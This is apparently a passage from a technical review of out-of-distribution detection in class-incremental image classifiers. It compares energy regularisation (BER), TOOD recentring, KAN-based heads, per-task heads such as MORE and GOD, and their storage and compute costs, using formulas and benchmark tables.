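The losses penalize known images whose energy is below a and substitute unknown images whose energy is above b. By default, a and b differ by 22. The signs in the published losses are inconsistent, so the formulas here follow Miao and colleagues' verbal description.

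Suppose a is 10 and later training lowers all the logits of a stored image by 12, taking its energy from 18 to 6. The cross-entropy doesn't change, but the energy penalty rises from 0 to 16.

Miao and colleagues don't blend stored images of old classes to stand in for unknown images. They argue that stored images tend to lie near the centre of their class, so training on these blends would teach the classifier to reject inputs that belong to old classes.

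They say that blending old and new images adds variety to the small buffer, but they set λ to 0.002. If λ is the weight of the new image, the blend is 99.8% stored image, and no pixel changes by more than about 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 255. Any benefit from L_old would then come almost entirely from the energy target for stored images.

The table shows the effect of each loss for iCaRL on CIFAR-100.

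| Energy losses | AUROC, six collections | FPR@95, six collections | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 83.7% | 70.7% | 56.2% |
| L_new only | 72.6% | 81.0% | 71.3% | 59.7% |
| L_old only | 71.9% | 81.7% | 70.8% | 59.3% |
| Both | 74.2% | 78.9% | 71.6% | 62.6% |

The gains of 2.2 and 1.6 points add up to the combined gain of 3.8, so the two losses seem to correct different errors. The improvement is smallest for CIFAR-10, whose images look most like the known ones.

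The row without energy losses uses the learner's original classifier, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the losses from the effect of retraining. Retraining the extra classifier with cross-entropy alone would separate them. The six other detectors that retrain a classifier also beat plain energy with iCaRL, and the best of them, NPOS, reaches 73.2%.

BER improves on energy for all four learners on both datasets. The gain in AUROC is smallest for FOSTER (0.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.2 on ImageNet-1K) and largest for iCaRL (3.8 and 3.2 points). FOSTER's gains may be small because its frozen old network already preserves the level of the old logits.

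BER has the highest AUROC in all eight combinations of learner and dataset, but its lead over the next-best detector is always less than one point (0.08 for BiC on CIFAR-100). The runner-up varies by learner, so BER's main advantage is that it works fairly consistently. When the threshold keeps 95% of known images, BER still accepts at least 74% of unknown ones on CIFAR-100 and at least 86% on ImageNet-1K.

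### BER against a correction without training

ElAraby and colleagues compared BER with TOOD, their method for bringing task energies to a common level. The table gives average incremental AUROCs, using the better of TOOD's two versions in each case. The results with BER come from one seed and the others from three.

| Score | iCaRL, CIFAR-10 | BiC, CIFAR-10 | iCaRL, CIFAR-100 | BiC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
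| Energy | 65.9% | 67.2% | 58.1% | 65.6% |
| TOOD | 66.5% | 71.6% | 58.9% | 68.8% |
| BER | 73.5% | 69.5% | 57.7% | 68.5% |
| BER and TOOD | 74.3% | 68.0% | 58.4% | 68.7% |

ElAraby and colleagues point out that TOOD alone beats BER, with or without TOOD added, in five of eight comparisons, counting AUROC and FPR@95 separately. But TOOD's largest lead over BER is 2.1 points, while BER leads TOOD by seven points of AUROC for iCaRL on CIFAR-10.

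With iCaRL on CIFAR-10, recentring the existing logits gained 0.6 points, while training a new classifier on the same frozen features gained 7.6. Much of the information needed to recognise unknown images was therefore still in the features, and the old head was not using it. The 7.6-point gain comes from one seed, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it is about five times the standard deviation of the energy score across seeds.

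On CIFAR-100, ElAraby and colleagues found that BER lowered iCaRL's AUROC by 0.4 points, whereas Miao and colleagues measured a gain of 3.8 points for the same learner and dataset. The drop is small enough to be noise, but noise is less likely to explain the missing gain. ElAraby and colleagues' iCaRL was also seven points less accurate than Miao and colleagues', and an extra classifier on frozen features can't recover distinctions that the feature extractor never learned.

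Combining BER with TOOD improves iCaRL slightly on both datasets but makes BiC 1.5 points worse on CIFAR-10. BER already sets an energy target for both old and new classes, which may leave TOOD little to correct.

### Replacing the linear head

A different head could make old outputs harder to disturb in the first place. Udayangani and colleagues compared several heads on CODA-Prompt.

A cosine head scales both the feature vector and each weight row to length 1. Its logits are cosines, so new classes can't gain an advantage from longer weight rows. A nearest-mean classifier, as used in iCaRL, compares the feature vector with the average feature vector of each class.

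A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) takes its name from a theorem about building functions of many variables out of functions of one variable. In the version that Udayangani and colleagues use, the head replaces each feature value z with a set of bell-shaped responses:

r_i(z) = exp(−(z − c_i)² / (2(αs)²))

The centres c_i are spaced s apart, and α sets the width of the bell curves. A linear layer then turns all the responses into logits. Training on one image mostly affects images with similar feature values.

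The response at a distance s from the centre is 0.61 with α = 1 and 0.14 with α = 0.5. Narrow bells can separate known images from unknown ones whose features differ only slightly, but they can also reject unusual examples of a known class.

Udayangani and colleagues' own version, TA-KAN, gives older tasks narrower bells. Task t of N has the width factor:

α_t = α_min + (1 − α_min)(t − 1)/(N − 1)

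With α_min = 0.5 and five tasks, the factors are 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1. Each task keeps its factor as later tasks are added. The network trains on each task at its assigned width, so the number of tasks must be known in advance. Udayangani and colleagues suggest giving any unplanned task a factor of 1, but most tasks in an open-ended sequence would then have the same width.

The correct width is unknown at test time, so the learner uses the width of the task whose CODA-Prompt key is most similar to the image.

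The same keys supply an optional correction to the score, which Udayangani and colleagues call guidance. If g is the image's highest cosine similarity to any key, the guided score is:

S(x) = MSP(x) · (1 + g)/2

For example, suppose a known image has an MSP of 0.70 and a similarity of 0.6, while an unknown image has an MSP of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.2. Their guided scores are 0.56 and 0.48, so guidance correctly ranks the known image above the unknown one. The calculation needs only the keys, not images from old tasks.

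### Where the new heads help

These results are for MSP at the last test of each sequence, averaged over sequences of 5, 10 and 20 tasks on CUB-200 and 5, 10, 20 and 40 tasks on ImageNet-R.

| Head | CUB-200, accuracy | CUB-200, AUROC | CUB-200, FPR@95 | ImageNet-R, accuracy | ImageNet-R, AUROC | ImageNet-R, FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 68.0% | 78.8% | 68.7% | 74.3% | 84.6% | 48.8% |
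| Cosine | 71.8% | 81.2% | 64.4% | 78.0% | 85.0% | 45.0% |
| Nearest mean | 79.7% | 76.1% | 77.2% | 76.6% | 84.6% | 46.3% |
| KAN | 78.4% | 82.0% | 63.5% | 77.3% | 85.1% | 43.6% |
| TA-KAN | 78.0% | 83.9% | 58.0% | 76.5% | 86.3% | 41.8% |
| TA-KAN with guidance | 78.0% | 84.4% | 55.8% | 76.5% | 86.3% | 41.6% |

On CUB-200, replacing the linear head with TA-KAN and guidance lowers the FPR@95 by nearly 13 points. A larger head alone doesn't explain the drop, because a multilayer perceptron with as many parameters as the KAN had an FPR@95 of 77.5%. Narrow bells don't explain it either, because setting α to 0.5 for every task gave an FPR@95 of 60.1%, compared with 58.0% for TA-KAN, and lowered accuracy by two points. Reversing the schedule, with wide bells for old tasks and narrow ones for new tasks, would test whether the order matters as Udayangani and colleagues suppose.

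The gains depend heavily on the number of tasks. On CUB-200, TA-KAN lowers the KAN's FPR@95 by only half a point with ten tasks, from 71.1% to 70.6%, compared with about eight points with five or 20 tasks. On ImageNet-R, TA-KAN with guidance improves the linear head's AUROC by half a point with five tasks and by almost five points with 40.

Udayangani and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on ImageNet-R to the variety within each class. A dog there may be a cartoon, an origami figure or a piece of graffiti, and narrow bell-shaped functions are poorly suited to such variety. With 20 tasks, TA-KAN improved the plain KAN's FPR@95 by 1.4 points, much less than the plain KAN's standard deviation of 7.8 points over three runs.

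The choice of score makes as much difference as the choice of head. On ImageNet-R, a linear head with an entropy score, which measures how evenly the softmax spreads its probability, has AUROCs of 87.2%, 88.0% and 86.5% for five, ten and 20 tasks. TA-KAN with guided MSP has lower AUROCs, at 85.9%, 86.9% and 86.1%, but a clearly lower FPR@95, at 42.6% against 52.6% with 20 tasks. On CUB-200 with ten tasks, a plain KAN with MaxLogit has an FPR@95 of 57.0%, more than 11 points lower than TA-KAN with guided MSP.

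With the energy score, TA-KAN's AUROC is 0.2 to 1.3 points lower than the plain KAN's in all six combinations of dataset and sequence length that Udayangani and colleagues report. The unequal widths may be responsible. The responses to one feature value add up to about 2.5 when α is 1 but only 1.25 when α is 0.5, so the linear layer receives smaller inputs for an image from an old task. Cross-entropy can correct the differences between logits but not their common level, so TA-KAN could create a gap in energy between old and new tasks that does not affect MSP.

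On CIFAR-100 with five tasks, a plain KAN with He and Zhu's post-hoc correction has an AUROC of 92.2%, compared with 91.3% for TA-KAN with guidance. TA-KAN is slightly better with 10 and 20 tasks. So a new head doesn't always outperform a correction to an existing one.

### Choosing a task before choosing a class

All these heads use one set of outputs for all tasks. A model can instead have a separate head for each task, trained only on that task's images. The task identity isn't given at test time, so the model must select which head's prediction to use.

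This splits classification into two problems. Each class c belongs to exactly one task t, so P(c | k, x) is zero for every other task k, and the sum over tasks has a single nonzero term:

P(c | x) = Σ_k P(c | k, x) P(k | x) = P(c | t, x) P(t | x)

If the head for vehicles gives "bus" a probability of 0.9 and the learner gives the vehicle task a probability of 0.6, the probability of "bus" is 0.54. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum of cross-entropy losses:

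−log P(c | x) = −log P(c | t, x) − log P(t | x)

In *Open-World Continual Learning*, Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023) use this decomposition to argue that class-incremental learning requires OOD detection. Neither loss on the right can be negative, so neither can exceed the total. A learner with a low overall loss must therefore be good at both classifying within a task and identifying the task.

A model that identifies the task also does OOD detection for each task. The detector for task k can use P(k | x) as its probability of accepting x. If t is the correct task, a wrong task k has a probability of at most 1 − P(t | x), because the probabilities of all tasks add up to 1. The loss of the detector for task k, −log(1 − P(k | x)), is therefore at most −log P(t | x). For example, if an image of a bus has a total probability of 0.9 for the class "bus", the vehicle detector accepts it with a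 probability of at least 0.9, and every other detector accepts it with a probability of at most 0.1.

The argument applies only to images from learned tasks. An image of a cat, learned in another task, is out-of-distribution for the vehicle head but not for the learner as a whole. Kim and colleagues state that good closed-world classification doesn't imply good detection of classes outside all learned tasks. Their theorem is therefore compatible with the benchmark results in which accuracy predicts little about how well a learner rejects unknown images.

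The converse, that good detectors make a good learner, weakens as tasks accumulate. Let q_k be the probability with which the detector for task k accepts an image. Kim and colleagues divide each q_k by the sum over all tasks to get task probabilities. Suppose q is 0.95 for the true task and 0.05 for every other task. With ten tasks, the true task's probability is 0.95/1.40, or 68%. With 100 tasks, it is 16%.

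To include unknown inputs, Kim and colleagues add an extra task that represents them:

P(unknown | x) = Π_k (1 − q_k) / (Σ_k q_k + Π_k (1 − q_k))

If x is unknown and each detector has a 5% probability of accepting it, the formula gives "unknown" a probability of 54% with 10 tasks and 0.1% with 100. The detectors therefore have to improve as tasks are added to keep this probability from falling.

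### Protected heads and fixed anchors

Kim and colleagues put the argument into practice by combining methods that prevent forgetting in task-incremental learning with CSI, an OOD detector trained by comparing altered copies of images. HAT+CSI learns masks that protect the parts of the network each task uses, while Sup+CSI finds a sparse subnetwork for each task. Both join the outputs of all heads at test time and choose the class with the largest output, and neither stores old images. Gupta, Angioni and colleagues' method also infers the task from detector scores, using OOD detection in place of a replay buffer.

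In *Geometry-driven OOD Detectors Are Class-Incremental Learners*, Jia, Gao and colleagues try to make the heads comparable by giving them all the same geometry. Their method, GOD, uses a frozen pretrained transformer with small trainable adapters. Each head has a fixed unit vector, called an anchor, for each class, and training moves the class's features towards its anchor. In a task with C classes, the angle between any two anchors is the same, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1).

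The logit of a class is the cosine between the image's features and that class's anchor. With ten classes, an image whose features align exactly with its class's anchor has a logit of 1 for that class and −0.11 for the other nine. No head can produce a logit above 1, however long it trains. A second loss adds an angular margin, which pulls the images of a class closer to their anchor.

Jia and colleagues justify this geometry with an upper bound on how far a head separates its own images from those of other tasks. But raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the separation itself increases, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

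The table gives accuracy over all classes after the last task, with one seed and the same class order for every method.

| Dataset and tasks | GOD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 88.1% | 87.3% |
| ImageNet-R, 5 tasks | 81.6% | 78.5% |
| ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | 79.2% | 77.6% |
| Stanford Cars, 5 tasks | 77.9% | 71.5% |
| Stanford Cars, 10 tasks | 66.8% | 61.8% |

The gains are largest on Stanford Cars, whose classes are similar-looking car models. Higher accuracy is some evidence, by Kim and colleagues' argument, that each head rejects images from the other heads' tasks. It is little evidence that the heads reject images that belong to no learned task, and Jia and colleagues' main results don't include an AUROC or FPR@95 for such images.

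### Whether separate heads remove the problem

If a head and the features that feed it are frozen after their task, later training can't lower its scores. An image from the first task keeps its original logits. An operator could set each head's threshold once, on held-out images, since the same share of images from that head's task would pass at every later step.

However, training heads separately leaves their logit levels unrelated. Suppose the largest logit for an image of a bus is 6 in its own head and 4 in another. Adding 3 to every logit in the other head doesn't change that head's softmax probabilities or training loss, but it raises the head's largest logit for the bus to 7, above the 6 in the correct head. Cross-entropy leaves one such constant free for each image in a single head, but one for each image and each head when heads are trained separately, and training never compares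 logits across heads.

Cosine logits have the same limits in every head, which removes differences in scale, but typical scores can still differ between heads. One task's classes may be easy to pull close to their anchors and have logits around 0.9, while another's reach only 0.6. An unknown image with a logit of 0.7 in the easy task's head would then score above most known images of the hard task.

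Recentring in the style of TOOD could correct such differences, and separate heads make it easier. If a head never changes, the learner can record the mean and spread of the head's scores when it finishes the task, while it still has plenty of images. It wouldn't need to keep any of those images to update the figures later.

Recentring doesn't stop false acceptances from accumulating across heads, which could happen with TOOD on 100 tasks. If ten heads make independent errors, each can accept only 0.5% of unknown images to keep the total at 5%. Each new head therefore requires stricter thresholds for the old ones, even though their scores haven't changed, and stricter thresholds reject more known images.

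Udayangani and colleagues provide some direct evidence by testing MORE, an earlier method by Kim, Liu and Ke with a separate head for each task. MORE uses stored images from other tasks as examples of what a head should reject. Here are its AUROCs on CIFAR-100, alongside those of a single linear head on CODA-Prompt:

| Learner | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single linear head | 90.7% | 89.3% | 86.3% |
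| MORE | 89.2% | 86.9% | 79.2% |

MORE loses ten points as the number of tasks grows from five to 20, while the single head loses less than five. On ImageNet-R, MORE's average AUROC is 80.1%, against 84.6% for the single head. We would expect these results if errors accumulated across heads. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the heads, because the two learners also train differently, and MORE's fixed buffer of 1,000 images holds fewer images per task in longer sequences. Comparing each head's AUROC with the AUROC of all the heads combined would show how much of the loss comes from combining their scores.

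GOD also shows how saving computation can make the scores of old, separate heads drift again. In its fast mode, every head uses features from a single adapter, a running average of those trained on different tasks, and that average keeps changing. The slower mode uses the fast result to select the tasks of the three most likely classes, then processes the image again with those tasks' adapters. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, the slower mode raises final accuracy after five tasks from 59.8% to 64.0%.

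### Storage, training and parameters

| Method | Stored images | Extra training | Extra parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BER | Replay buffer, 2,000 on CIFAR-100 | Ten epochs on one layer after each task | A second classifier |
| TA-KAN | None | Under 1% more time per epoch | Several weights per feature and class instead of one |
| HAT+CSI | None | Contrastive training, then the head, for each task | A mask and a head per task |
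| MORE | 1,000 in Udayangani and colleagues' tests | A head per task, trained to reject stored images | A head per task |
| GOD | None | Adapters and a projection for each task | Adapters in three of 12 transformer blocks and a projection, per task |

BER's extra classifier is small, with 6,500 parameters for a ResNet-32's 64 features and 100 classes. The larger obstacle is that BER needs stored images from old classes, so a hospital or bank that has to delete them can't use it.

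TA-KAN has no more parameters than a plain KAN and is barely slower than a linear head, at 4.59 milliseconds per image against 4.57, because the transformer accounts for almost all the computation in both cases. Udayangani and colleagues used a small held-out set to choose α_min, and set it to 0.25 instead of 0.5 for the sequence of 40 tasks, so the width may need retuning for sequences of different lengths.

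GOD limits its growth by sharing the adapters in the first nine transformer blocks. It trains these adapters on the first task and then freezes them. With five tasks on ImageNet-A, GOD has 2.6 million trainable parameters, compared with 4.7 to 4.9 million for the six methods Jia and colleagues compare it with. Its slower mode takes 9.2 seconds, and its fast mode takes 3.8. TA-KAN and GOD also depend on a large pretrained transformer, whereas BER has been effective on small ResNets trained from scratch. So although TA-KAN and GOD need little storage, they have to run a much larger network for every image.
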